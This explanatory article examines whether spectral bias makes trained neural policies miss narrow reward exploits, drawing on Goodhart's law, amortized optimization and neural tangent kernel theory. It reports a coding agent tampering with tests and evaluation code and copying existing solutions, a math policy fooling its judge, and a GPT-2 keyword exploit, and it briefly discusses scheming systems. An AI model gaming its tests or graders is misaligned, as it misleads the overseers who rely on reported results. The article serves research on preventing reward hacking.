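# Smoothness bias and whether trained neural policies miss narrow, exploit-like optima

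## Background: trained policies, proxy rewards and exploits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for what it did, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Training produces a policy, which is a function that maps a situation to an action or to a probability for each available action. In most current systems that function is a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The score rarely captures everything the designers want, so a policy can score well by doing something they would reject. Researchers disagree about how readily neural networks learn such behaviour. Networks tend to fit smooth patterns before jagged ones, and some researchers infer that training will miss the rare, narrow strategies that get the highest scores but are the worst for the designers' purposes.

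### A coding agent and its tests

One example of a trained policy is a coding agent, a language model that receives a software repository with a bug, edits files, runs commands and submits a repair. Training it requires a score that a machine can calculate very often and with little computation. The score usually comes from a test suite, with a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) explains how it builds such tasks for Alibaba's Qwen models. It takes a real code change from GitHub, separates the repair from its accompanying tests, and restores the repository to its state before the repair. It then checks that the tests fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one.

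The designers want a working repair. Passing the tests is the proxy reward, meaning the score that training increases as a stand-in for that goal. The agent has at least two ways to earn a reward of 1, repairing the bug and altering the tests. Altering the tests is an exploit, meaning behaviour that earns high proxy reward without doing the intended task, and using an exploit is called reward hacking. A proxy can also go wrong without an exploit. For example, the Qwen Team found tests that required a typographical error in the output, and task descriptions that relied on private Slack conversations.

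An automated review of attempts by Qwen-Turbo, one of the team's models, found tampering with the tests in 3.69% of them and with the surrounding evaluation machinery in 8.25%. The team had already closed the obvious loopholes. Tampering does not seem to have helped, since attempts with test tampering passed 47% of the time, compared with 60% for the model's attempts overall. That comparison is rough, because an agent may tamper mostly on tasks it is already failing.

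The standard way to train such an agent is a policy gradient method, which samples actions from the current policy and makes those with above-average reward more likely. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at one task and two of them pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above average and each failing one is 0.25 below. The update shifts the weights to make the two passing attempts more probable and the other six less so. If one attempt passed by repairing the bug and the other by altering the tests, the update reinforces both equally. It does not reinforce attempts that the policy never samples. GRPO, a policy gradient method common for language models, also scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt, but rescales the scores.

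To study reward hacking, researchers therefore need a second score that is not used in training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four open models with GRPO on 1,461 programming problems. The reward came from a leaky evaluator, which a program can fool, plus a small formatting term. A strict evaluator was used only for auditing. When the leaky pass rate rises and the strict one does not, the difference measures reward hacking.

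### Goodhart's law

The general worry about proxies predates reinforcement learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the remark through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it. The familiar wording is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

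Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* separated four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail to serve the goal, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, gave each a simple model. The mildest is regressional Goodhart. If the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, whatever scores highest on the proxy probably had lucky noise, so it will probably turn out somewhat worse than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Tall players are still better than average, but not as good as their height would suggest, and a statistician can correct for that.

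Extremal Goodhart is the form of Goodhart's law that matters for exploits. The proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but stops tracking it at the highest scores, because different causes operate there. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, reached 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder, so there was no reason to expect the usual link between height and basketball ability to hold for him. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, the failure can arise from fitting too simple a relationship to a limited range of observations, or from a real change in the relationship past some threshold.

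The coding agent fits the threshold version. Suppose an honest agent could solve at most 70 of 100 tasks because the rest are too hard or have faulty tests. Among honest agents, the number of passes predicts the number of repairs very well from 0 to 70. Any passes beyond 70 must come from exploits. An agent that alters the tests every time scores 100 and repairs nothing. Nobody could tell from honest agents' data alone that passes stop predicting repairs above 70.

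El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of over-optimizing a proxy depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. They distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the proxy too far is merely useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. Long tails favour the strong law. An exploit that alters the tests produces a discrepancy about as large as the scoring allows.

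Two further results make the worry precise for reinforcement learning. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there is some pair of policies that the proxy ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other way:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

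where $J(\pi)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average. They prove that over the set of all policies, randomised ones included, practically every imperfect proxy is hackable. The only exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and rewards that are the same for every policy.

Their cleaning robot example shows how easily a proxy can reverse a true ranking. The owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean and values each at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. This proxy never reverses a true ranking if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, but it can if the robot acts at random. For example, cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both measures, while cleaning the attic 90% of the time and always cleaning the kitchen scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. Policies that output probabilities, such as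 language models, are random in this way.

Skalse and colleagues note, however, that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. They prove that there is a pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, but not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. They call for work on how likely that is.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tracked how the true reward changed as they optimized imperfect proxies with gradually increasing pressure. They used many small artificial environments, mostly grids, trees and random networks of states. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. They explain this geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state. These points form a many-sided solid, and each reward function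 is a direction in that space. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, moving along it also raises the true reward until the path hits a face of the solid. The path then has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

That experiment used no neural network. Its optimizer was value iteration, which solves small problems like these almost exactly, so the 19.3% figure applies to a near-ideal maximizer with an adjustable limit on how hard it optimizes.

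### Direct and amortized optimization

A chess engine and a trained policy both produce good moves, but they do different things at the moment of choice. The engine searches. Given a position, it works through possible continuations and picks the best move it can find for that position. This is direct optimization, and in symbols it is

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a \, Q(x,a),$$

where $x$ is the situation, $a$ ranges over the possible actions, and $Q(x,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $x$. For the coding agent, $x$ would be the task, $a$ a complete submission, and $Q$ the chance that the tests pass.

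Amortized optimization does the work in advance. Training looks for a single set of weights $\theta$ that does best on average:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\,Q(x, \pi_\theta(x))\,\big].$$

$\pi_\theta(x)$ is the action that the network outputs in situation $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}$ is the average over the situations that training presents. If the policy outputs probabilities, the average also runs over the actions it samples. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) uses these two formulas, in slightly different notation, to describe a large family of reinforcement-learning methods. Training maximizes over weights instead of actions, and the same weights determine the action in every situation, so a change that increases reward on one task will usually alter what the network does on others.

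Amortized methods are attractive because they are fast. The term comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over time. Statisticians use it for methods that do a large computation once, in training, and then answer each new question with very little more. Amos timed an image model that produced a batch of answers in 0.4 milliseconds, while a fresh optimization of similar quality took 8 seconds.

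Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* brought the distinction between direct and amortized optimization into the debate about AI risk. On this account, policy gradient methods are amortized because the reward updates the network only during training. Afterwards, the network applies whatever behavior was rewarded in old situations to new ones.

Real systems often mix amortized and direct optimization. The Go program AlphaGo used a network to suggest moves and a search to choose among them. A coding agent mixes the two more loosely. It can run the tests it has access to, read the failure message and try again. This is close to what Amos calls a semi-amortized model, which uses the objective while computing its answer. Millidge likewise compares step-by-step reasoning in language models to a very basic form of direct optimization. The word "amortized" therefore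 describes a single pass through the network better than it describes a whole agent working for an hour.

### The amortization gap

One set of weights for all situations means that the network's answer will usually fall somewhat short of the best one. The shortfall is the amortization gap:

$$\text{gap}(x) = \max_a Q(x,a) - Q(x,\pi_\theta(x)).$$

The term comes from Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. They studied image models in which a network guesses the settings of a probability distribution for each picture, and measured how much worse those guesses were than settings optimized separately for each picture. With the simpler of their two distributions, the gap was 1.34 nats (a unit of information) on handwritten digits, 4.22 on pictures of clothing and 37.47 on small colour photographs. The gap grew with the difficulty of the data.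 A larger network reduced it to 1.11 on the digits and 3.09 on the clothing.

Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, applied the idea to reinforcement-learning policies for simulated robots. They found that the gap had only a minor effect on the finished policies' scores. It did hinder exploration, because a policy with a poor estimate of the best action does not sample the high-value region around it.

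A toy version of the coding agent shows how a gap can involve an exploit. Suppose there are three repositories, A, B and C. An honest repair passes the tests with probability 0.8 in each. Altering the tests always fails in A and B, where the test files are locked, and always works in C, where they are not. Suppose the network cannot tell the repositories apart, so it must do the same thing in all three.

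| Repository | Repair the bug | Alter the tests | Direct optimizer earns | Network earns | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (locked) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B (locked) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C (open) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.8 | 0.07 |

The direct optimizer repairs the bug in repositories A and B and alters the tests in C. The network's best option is to repair the bug everywhere, which earns an average of 0.8, because altering the tests everywhere would earn only 0.33. In C, it earns 0.2 less than the direct optimizer, entirely because it misses the exploit.

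If nine in ten repositories are open instead, altering the tests everywhere earns 0.9 on average and repairing everywhere still earns 0.8, so the best weights produce an agent that always cheats. The agent still falls short of the maximum reward, but only in the one locked repository in ten, where it earns nothing and an honest repair would earn 0.8. Being a poor maximizer therefore protects against an exploit only when the exploit is rarely available. A real network can read file permissions, so it could learn to cheat only where cheating works. How soon it would learn that distinction depends partly on spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones.

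People who argue that Goodhart's law could end in catastrophe have usually had a direct optimizer in mind. Millidge attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, the idea of a direct optimizer with unbounded power, for which only the design of the reward function matters. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a post on how to limit that power, explains that searching for the policy with the highest estimated value also means searching for the one whose value is most overestimated. It proposes choosing at random among fairly good policies, with the amount of randomness set by how much one trusts the estimate. *Embedded Agency* similarly argues that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart and that optimizing too hard leads away from them.

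A trained network does not perfectly maximize its proxy reward, and Millidge concludes, with considerable uncertainty, that amortized systems are probably much safer. The shortfall alone does not support that conclusion, because it measures how much proxy reward the network fails to collect, not whether the missing reward would have come from honest solutions or exploits. Karwowski and colleagues prevented every fall in true reward by stopping optimization early, but they chose the stopping point using a known limit on how far the proxy could differ from the goal, and they lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. Ordinary training does not control so carefully which reward the network misses. Qwen-Turbo passed the tests in only about 60% of its attempts, far from maximizing its proxy, yet in 4.32% of attempts it looked for an existing solution to copy, and 72% of those attempts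 passed.

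## The argument that smooth networks miss narrow exploits

Spectral bias gives one reason to expect that the proxy reward a trained network misses would have come mostly from exploits. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Extreme exploits are narrow. The behaviours that combine the highest proxy reward with the worst true results occupy small regions, and the behaviour around them earns ordinary reward.
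2. Networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that most improves the score, fit broad patterns first and fine detail late or never.
3. The amortization gap is therefore largest at the exploits.
4. Trained policies therefore fall short of the strategies that Goodhart arguments warn about, even when the proxy reward is badly flawed.

Various researchers hold one or two of these claims, but none of the writers discussed below asserts all four. Some who think exploits are narrow have seen ordinary training find them.

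### The strongest version

The best form of the argument is that a network in training learns to earn the honest part of the available reward sooner and more completely than the exploit part, even if it can learn exploits. If developers stopped training at a sensible point, the policy would have learned mostly honest skills. A direct optimizer with the same proxy score would get more of that score from exploits.

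This argument has some support because training maximizes the average reward across many tasks. Suppose an exploit works on one coding task in 1,000, and the reward for each task is at most 1. Missing the exploit lowers the average reward by at most 0.001, while raising the rate of honest repairs from 60% to 61% adds 0.01, ten times as much. Learning the exploit therefore adds little to the average reward, but a direct optimizer working on the one vulnerable task can gain the full reward.

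Experiments in robot control give this argument some support. Many robot control methods train a value network alongside the policy to estimate how much total reward each action will bring. The policy learns to choose actions that the value network rates highly, so an overestimate works like a flaw in a proxy reward. Marino and colleagues compared ordinary policies, which choose an action in one pass, with policies that revise their choice several times using feedback from the value network. The revising policies got closer to the best-rated action, but at the usual settings they also made the overestimates worse. Increasing a penalty on uncertain estimates from 1 to 2.5 reduced the problem. In this experiment, a smaller amortization gap was associated with more exploitation of errors. The policies differ only in degree, though, since Amos warns that one-pass policies can also over-optimize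 a value estimate early in training.

A one-pass policy may also sample actions from the wrong region. In these robot tasks, its actions usually follow a single bell curve around one best guess. Marino and colleagues found two separate regions of high-value actions in one state of a simulated robot called Ant. The revising policy could reach either region, depending on where it started, but a one-pass policy of this kind covers only one. If an exploit lay in the other region, the policy would seldom sample it and so would seldom learn its value. Language models are less restricted because they can give substantial probability to several very different answers.

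### Who holds which part

The claim that exploits are narrow has its fullest defence in work by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that reward hacking often corresponds to sharp peaks of the proxy reward. Their proof considers pairs of similar answers. Suppose two answers are at most a distance $\delta$ apart, and the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The true rewards of the two answers then differ by at most $L\delta$. If their proxy rewards differ by more than some larger amount $K$, the proxy must be wrong about the pair. When a policy produces such pairs with probability $P$, the proxy's excess error in predicting which of two answers people prefer is at least

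$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P,$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference.

If the true reward is smooth, a sharp peak in the proxy is a sign of error. The argument about smooth networks depends on the converse, that errors take the form of sharp peaks. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover flat regions where the proxy is wrong. For example, if a scoring model steadily favoured longer answers, a policy could exploit it by writing longer and longer answers, without ever finding a narrow peak.

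They also do not think training misses the sharp peaks. In one run, a small Qwen model practised school mathematics problems, and a larger model that had the right answers judged its work. The policy learned to fool the judge, and its true score collapsed. The gradient grew at the same time, which indicates steeper terrain. Adding a penalty on the size of the gradient prevented the collapse. Gradient descent with random batches of data is already mildly biased towards flat regions, but evidently not enough to keep this policy away from the exploit.

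*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* describes another remedy based on a similar intuition. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a language model on a score that approximates people's ratings. Good writing depends on how thousands of words fit together, so using a few particular words more often should not change the score drastically. If it does, the model has probably found a flaw in the score. The method discourages words that look like shortcuts. There would be little need for it if ordinary training overlooked such shortcuts.

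Millidge reaches a similar conclusion without relying on spectral bias or the shape of the reward. Given enough computation, a planner that searches can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour. An amortized agent's behaviour in new situations depends on how well its network generalizes, and Millidge doubts that current networks generalize accurately very far from their training data. Amortized agents are also limited by their need for data, since an amortized chess player would have to see millions of games, while a program that searches needs only the rules. Millidge infers that amortized agents will mostly stay near their previous behaviour and are less likely to make sudden jumps in ability. The argument depends on the training data giving little weight to unsafe outcomes.

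*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, by Belrose and Pope (2024), does mention spectral bias, but in a brief list of reasons why training is unlikely to produce a scheming AI system. Such a system would pretend to share its developers' aims while planning to escape their control. Spectral bias is a bias toward low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little as their inputs change. The paper argues that this bias works against scheming because a schemer would have to behave well in tests and then change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues that it could escape.

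They do not extend this to reward exploits. In one of their hypothetical examples, a hospital system generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, they expect it to pick something like cleaning the operating room constantly and never performing the surgery. That plan is an exploit, though not a scheme, and the system finds it by direct search.

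The case against scheming does not carry over easily to exploits. A schemer that behaves well in training earns the same reward as an honest agent, so a preference for smoother functions can break the tie. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment with a similar tie, in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately created networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Many lay close to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5% on new data. Those bad networks had no advantage in training, but an exploit often does, because it earns more reward than the honest behaviour it replaces. The bias then has to withstand a steady push toward the exploit, not just break a tie.

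An introductory article on AISafety.info states the inference more generally, suggesting that if a behaviour is high-frequency, we can have some confidence that networks will fail to learn it by default. Adding the premise that exploits are high-frequency would give most of the argument that smooth networks miss them, but the article's example is again scheming.

*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about policy gradient methods that do no planning, addresses a related question. It defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. An agent that doesn't meet this definition can still use exploits. For example, a coding agent might alter tests because doing so worked in training, without having any general preference for reward.

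### Four meanings of "narrow"

These writers do not all mean the same thing by a sharp or high-frequency behaviour. An exploit can be narrow in at least four senses:

- **Narrow in action:** a small change to the action loses the reward.
- **Narrow in situation:** the right action changes abruptly between similar situations.
- **Narrow in weights:** a small change to the network's weights loses the behaviour.
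- **Rare at the start:** the starting policy almost never produces it. The probability that it does is the exploit's propensity.

An experiment in *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* used GPT-2 small, an early language model, to continue the phrase "Of the existential philosophers,". The score measured how positive the text was, from about −0.5 to 0.5, but any text containing the word "Nietzsche" scored 1. After ordinary training of 50 agents, the word appeared in 85% of their texts, compared with 26% under the modified method.

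The exploit is narrow in action, since replacing "Nietzsche" with "Kierkegaard" loses the bonus. It is not narrow in situation, because the same word pays every time. It was probably not rare at the start either, given that the prompt asks for existential philosophers. Changing the rule for the bonus changes these answers one at a time:

| Imagined rule for the bonus | Narrow in action? | Narrow in situation? | Rare at the start? |
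|---|---|---|---|
| "Nietzsche" always pays | Yes | No | Probably not |
| "Nietzsche" pays if the prompt has an even number of letters and costs reward otherwise | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| A particular string of twelve random letters always pays | Yes | No | Yes |
| Any favourable adjective pays | No | No | No |

It is harder to tell from the rule whether an exploit is narrow in weight space. In another test, the experimenter took ten agents trained with a bonus for every repetition of the word and moved their weights along the direction of steepest curvature. Very close to the trained weights, the reward surface looked similar for these agents and for agents trained without the bonus. With larger moves, the surface around the hacking agents looked more like a mountain. The difference was clearer when the experimenter moved only the last layer, as reward dropped sharply on one side for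 the hacking agents and barely changed for the others.

Two networks with identical behaviour can still differ in this sense. GPT-2 contains pairs of weight matrices that affect the output only through their product. Making one matrix ten times larger and the other ten times smaller leaves every output unchanged, but a fixed-size nudge to the smaller matrix now has ten times the effect. The behaviour is more fragile to that nudge but no more intricate.

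The argument is weak here because the evidence that exploits are narrow mostly concerns actions, whereas spectral bias in a policy concerns how its output varies with the situation. A policy that writes "Nietzsche" after every prompt is about as smooth as a function can be, so the bias gives no reason to expect a network to miss it, even if very few words win. Only the even-letters version of the exploit requires fine detail in the policy.

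The argument partly holds for methods that use a value network, because that network has to estimate reward as a function of the action and may smooth away a narrow spike. GRPO has no value network, so if a sampled answer hits the spike, the update uses the full reward. Spectral bias does not determine how likely the policy is to sample such an answer.

### Replies on the forums

Much of the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay concerned how to count an AI system's possible goals. Under the AISafety.info article, a commenter asked what "frequency" corresponds to in behaviour, and whether it meant complexity or overfitting. Someone replied that this is unclear, because frequency is a low-level property and there is no obvious way to build high-level strategies out of low-frequency parts and judge whether the result is low-frequency. The same person found the argument against scheming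 too vague for this reason, but thought rival claims about the simplicity of maximizing utility were about as hand-wavy.

Whether the coding agent can edit a test file may depend on a single character in a directory listing, so the rule "alter the tests if the file is editable" changes abruptly as a function of the raw text. If the network already has an internal signal for whether it can edit the file, the same rule is a simple function of that signal. The rule's frequency therefore depends on how we measure the distance between situations. Ackermann and colleagues face the same difficulty in measuring the distance between answers. Their theory assumes continuous actions, and for text they suggest that distances in the language model's own representations might be a suitable substitute.

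Another reply questions the condition on which Millidge relies. A commenter pointed out that developers who train an agent with reinforcement learning would use much of any extra computation to gather more experience. With enough exploration, that experience would include the unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer finds, and the amortized agent would learn them. Removing them from the data might then be as difficult as removing them from a search. The objection is serious because a reinforcement-learning policy generates its own data. But it assumes that exploration reaches the exploit and that the network can represent when the exploit works, an ability that spectral bias might delay.

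Millidge's own postscript raises a third problem, that training may produce a network that itself searches. For some tasks, optimizing directly inside the network may be the best way to produce good answers. Millidge thought this would be difficult within a single pass, since current networks have a fixed number of steps and no loops, but more feasible across several passes. One commenter thought Millidge was overconfident about the difficulty within a single pass, arguing that nobody knows what architecture a search requires. Another noted that people can build a search around a trained network, in which case a limit on what one pass can compute would not limit the whole system.

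### What each side predicts

The two sides disagree most clearly about exploits that the policy does sample, but they also disagree about the effect of scale. If larger networks have smaller amortization gaps, as in the image models of Cremer and colleagues, any protection the gap provides could weaken as networks grow. A defender of the argument would have to say that the gap closes last at the exploits.

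A comment on Millidge's essay suggests a way to compare amortized with direct optimization using the same imperfect reward model. Developers can train a policy on the reward model's scores, or they can leave the policy unchanged, generate many answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

| Test | If smoothness protects | If the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| The policy sometimes samples an exploit that pays more than honest work | It learns honest skills first and the exploit late or never | The exploit spreads soon after the policy begins to sample it |
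| The exploit pays only in certain situations | The policy misses the condition even with repeated rewards | The policy learns the condition if it can detect the cue |
| A trained policy and a direct search reach the same proxy reward | The search has the lower true reward | The trained policy does about as badly, or worse |
| Developers use larger networks or train for longer | The gap at the exploits persists | The gap closes and reward hacking increases |

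The even-letters version of the Nietzsche exploit would be a much better test than an exploit that the policy never samples, which both sides expect training to miss. The policy would sample the word often enough to be rewarded for it, but would earn the full bonus only by learning a rule whose result changes with every added letter.

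## Theory of function fitting: coarse patterns first, fine detail later

Research on spectral bias estimates how long a network takes to learn a pattern like the even-letters rule for the "Nietzsche" bonus, and what shortens the delay.

### Frequency

A graph can show how likely the policy is to write "Nietzsche" at each prompt length, measured in letters. If the reward for writing the word rose slightly with prompt length, the ideal graph would slope gently upward. Under the even-letters rule, the ideal graph is high at every even number and low at every odd one. The frequency of a repeating pattern is the number of full cycles it completes over the range of inputs, so this pattern has a frequency of 50 for prompts of 1 to 100 letters.

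Fourier analysis breaks a function into waves, usually of many frequencies. The wave $\sin(2\pi kz)$, for example, completes $k$ cycles as $z$ goes from 0 to 1. Low-frequency waves form the function's broad shape, and high-frequency waves add edges and narrow peaks. *SimBa* (2024), a paper on networks for reinforcement learning, scores the complexity of a network's output by averaging its frequencies, with more weight on the stronger waves.

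### Low frequencies come first

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) gave the bias its name in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, from 200 evenly spaced points. The network used ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It learned the waves from lowest frequency to highest, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest.

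They also moved the weights of a trained network a short distance in random directions. The high-frequency parts of its output deteriorated well before the low-frequency parts. Behaviour that needs fine detail therefore also tends to occupy a narrow region of weight space. However, a network can be sensitive to small changes in its weights without computing anything intricate, as the rescaled matrices in GPT-2 show.

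In another experiment, they added high-frequency noise to the labels of handwritten digits. The network had fitted the true labels by about step 200, but its error on them then rose as it fitted the noise.

*On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports that the usual step-by-step methods for solving large systems of linear equations fit fine detail before coarse patterns, the reverse of spectral bias in neural networks. It reports that spectral bias also appears when researchers train networks with quasi-Newton methods, which use estimates of curvature to choose each step. The coarse-first order therefore seems to come largely from the networks.

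### Why fine detail takes longer

The standard explanation uses a simplified model of very wide networks. *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear derivation for networks that learn to output a number by reducing squared error.

All of a network's outputs depend on the same weights, so a training step on one example also changes the output on others. The neural tangent kernel measures how much:

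$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

It is large when a weight change that raises the output at $x'$ also raises it at $x$. In an infinitely wide network trained in very small steps, this kernel stays the same throughout training. Let $e(t)$ be the list of errors on all training examples at time $t$, let $K$ be the table of kernel values for every pair of examples, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate, which sets the step size. Then

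$$\frac{de}{dt} = -\eta K e.$$

The equation mixes the errors on different examples together. To separate them, we look for patterns of error that $K$ rescales without changing their shape. Each such pattern is a mode, and its scaling factor is its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. If $e_i$ is the amount of error in mode $i$, the equation becomes

$$\frac{de_i}{dt} = -\eta\lambda_i e_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_i(t) = e_i(0)\,e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}.$$

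The error in each mode shrinks exponentially at a rate set by that mode's eigenvalue. Correcting the network's output on one example shifts its output on neighbouring examples in a similar way. Slowly varying modes have large eigenvalues because neighbours need similar corrections, so a step on one helps the others. When a mode varies rapidly, neighbours need opposite corrections, which mostly cancel and leave the eigenvalue small.

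Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for examples spread evenly around a circle. In this case the modes are ordinary waves. The eigenvalue of a wave with frequency $k$ shrinks roughly as $1/k^2$, so learning time should grow roughly as $k^2$. In four real networks, one with ten hidden layers, learning time grew as $k$ to a power between 1.94 and 2.15.

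If the eigenvalues are exactly $k^{-2}$ and the learning rate is 1, reducing a mode's error to 1% of its starting value takes $\ln(100)\,k^2 \approx 4.6\,k^2$ units of time.

| Mode | Eigenvalue | Time to reach 1% error | Error left at time 4.6 | Error left at time 460 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 1% | Practically none |
| 10 | 0.01 | 460 | 95.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 46,000 | 99.95% | 95.5% |

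When the network has nearly learned mode 10, it has barely started on mode 100. The even-letters comb, with 50 cycles, would take about 11,500 units to learn if the network received only the letter count.

Real delays can be much longer than the square law predicts. When Basri and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of frequencies 4 and 14, it fitted the slower wave after 50 epochs (passes through the data) and the whole mixture only after about 22,000. That is 440 times as long, while the law gives a factor of about 12. Part of the difference may come from how closely the network had to fit at each point, but the law is clearly better at showing how delays grow than at predicting how long a particular run will take.

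The rate also depends on the design of the network. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) explains that the slowdown is polynomial in frequency for ReLU units but exponential for perfectly smooth ones, and that small learning rates and plain gradient descent should make the bias stronger. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports a weaker bias in Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn the shape of their units' response curves. However, these networks have a more sharply curved error surface and train less stably.

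### From a narrow peak to a long delay

An exploit that pays only in a small range of situations corresponds to a narrow bump in the function that the network has to learn. Consider the bump $e^{-\pi x^2/w^2}$, which has height 1 and the same area as a rectangle of width $w$. Fourier analysis gives the strength of each frequency in it:

$$w\,e^{-\pi w^2k^2}.$$

The strength is nearly constant at low frequencies and falls to about 4% of its maximum at $k = 1/w$, so reproducing the bump requires frequencies up to about $1/w$. A bump one tenth as wide as the whole range needs frequencies up to about 10, and one a hundredth as wide needs up to about 100. Under the square law, halving the width quadruples the delay.

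In the meantime, the network learns a lower, broader version of the bump. Suppose $w = 0.01$ and the network has learned all frequencies up to 10. Those waves add up to a broad hill about a fifth as high as the true peak. If this were a value network's estimate of reward, a policy that followed it might still move towards the peak.

More input dimensions can make the delay much longer. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020) found that the time to learn a pattern of frequency $k$ grows as $k^d$ for inputs on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. By this scaling, a pattern of frequency 10 takes 100 times as long to learn as one of frequency 1 in two dimensions, and 100,000 times as long in five.

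None of this limits what the network can eventually learn. If an eigenvalue is above zero, the error in that mode keeps shrinking. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, build on a result that all eigenvalues are above zero for infinitely wide, deep ReLU networks. They extend the theory to value learning, where new data keep arriving and the targets change as the network's estimates improve, and find that the kernel still stays constant. Their analysis assumes an environment without randomness, and they tested it on a simple grid.

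Networks can also learn extremely jagged targets. When Basri and colleagues randomly changed half the labels on a set of handwritten digits, the network's accuracy on correctly labelled test images rose sharply, then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels. Stopping at the peak would have given a network that had learned mostly the real pattern. This is the strongest evidence for the idea that smoothness protects against exploits, but the protection depends on when training stops.

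In practice, networks can learn fine detail so slowly that it hardly matters whether they would eventually learn it. Tancik and colleagues found that standard networks essentially never fitted the highest frequencies in their tests. But a high-frequency feature's importance to the training objective can partly offset this slowness. *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of networks that learn to solve differential equations, found that the network learned high-frequency features slowly at first but eventually learned them when they counted for more in the objective.

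The exponential formula shows how a large reward could have a similar effect. At time 4.6, the network has learned 99% of mode 1 but only 4.5% of mode 10. If mode 10 is ten times as tall as mode 1, that 4.5% is 0.45 times the height of mode 1. A value network might therefore steer a policy towards a very high-reward exploit while still badly underestimating its value. The effect is limited for the coding agent, whose reward cannot exceed 1.

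### Evidence from reinforcement learning

*Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (Yang, Ajay and Agrawal, 2022) shows that a simple task can have a very jagged value function. In its toy problem, the state is a point between 0 and 1, and the reward is the point's position. Each of two actions moves the point according to a random line with ten kinks. The value of a state depends on applying these kinked lines repeatedly, so small differences in the starting point grow into large differences in later reward. The further ahead the agent looks, the more high-frequency detail the value function contains.

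A four-layer network trained for 400 epochs missed much of this detail. The cause could have been the usual method, which trains a value network partly on its own estimates, so the researchers also trained the network directly on the correct values. It still missed the detail, and so did a network with twelve layers. The original network fit the function well when trained for 2,000 epochs, so it could represent the function but had needed more updates.

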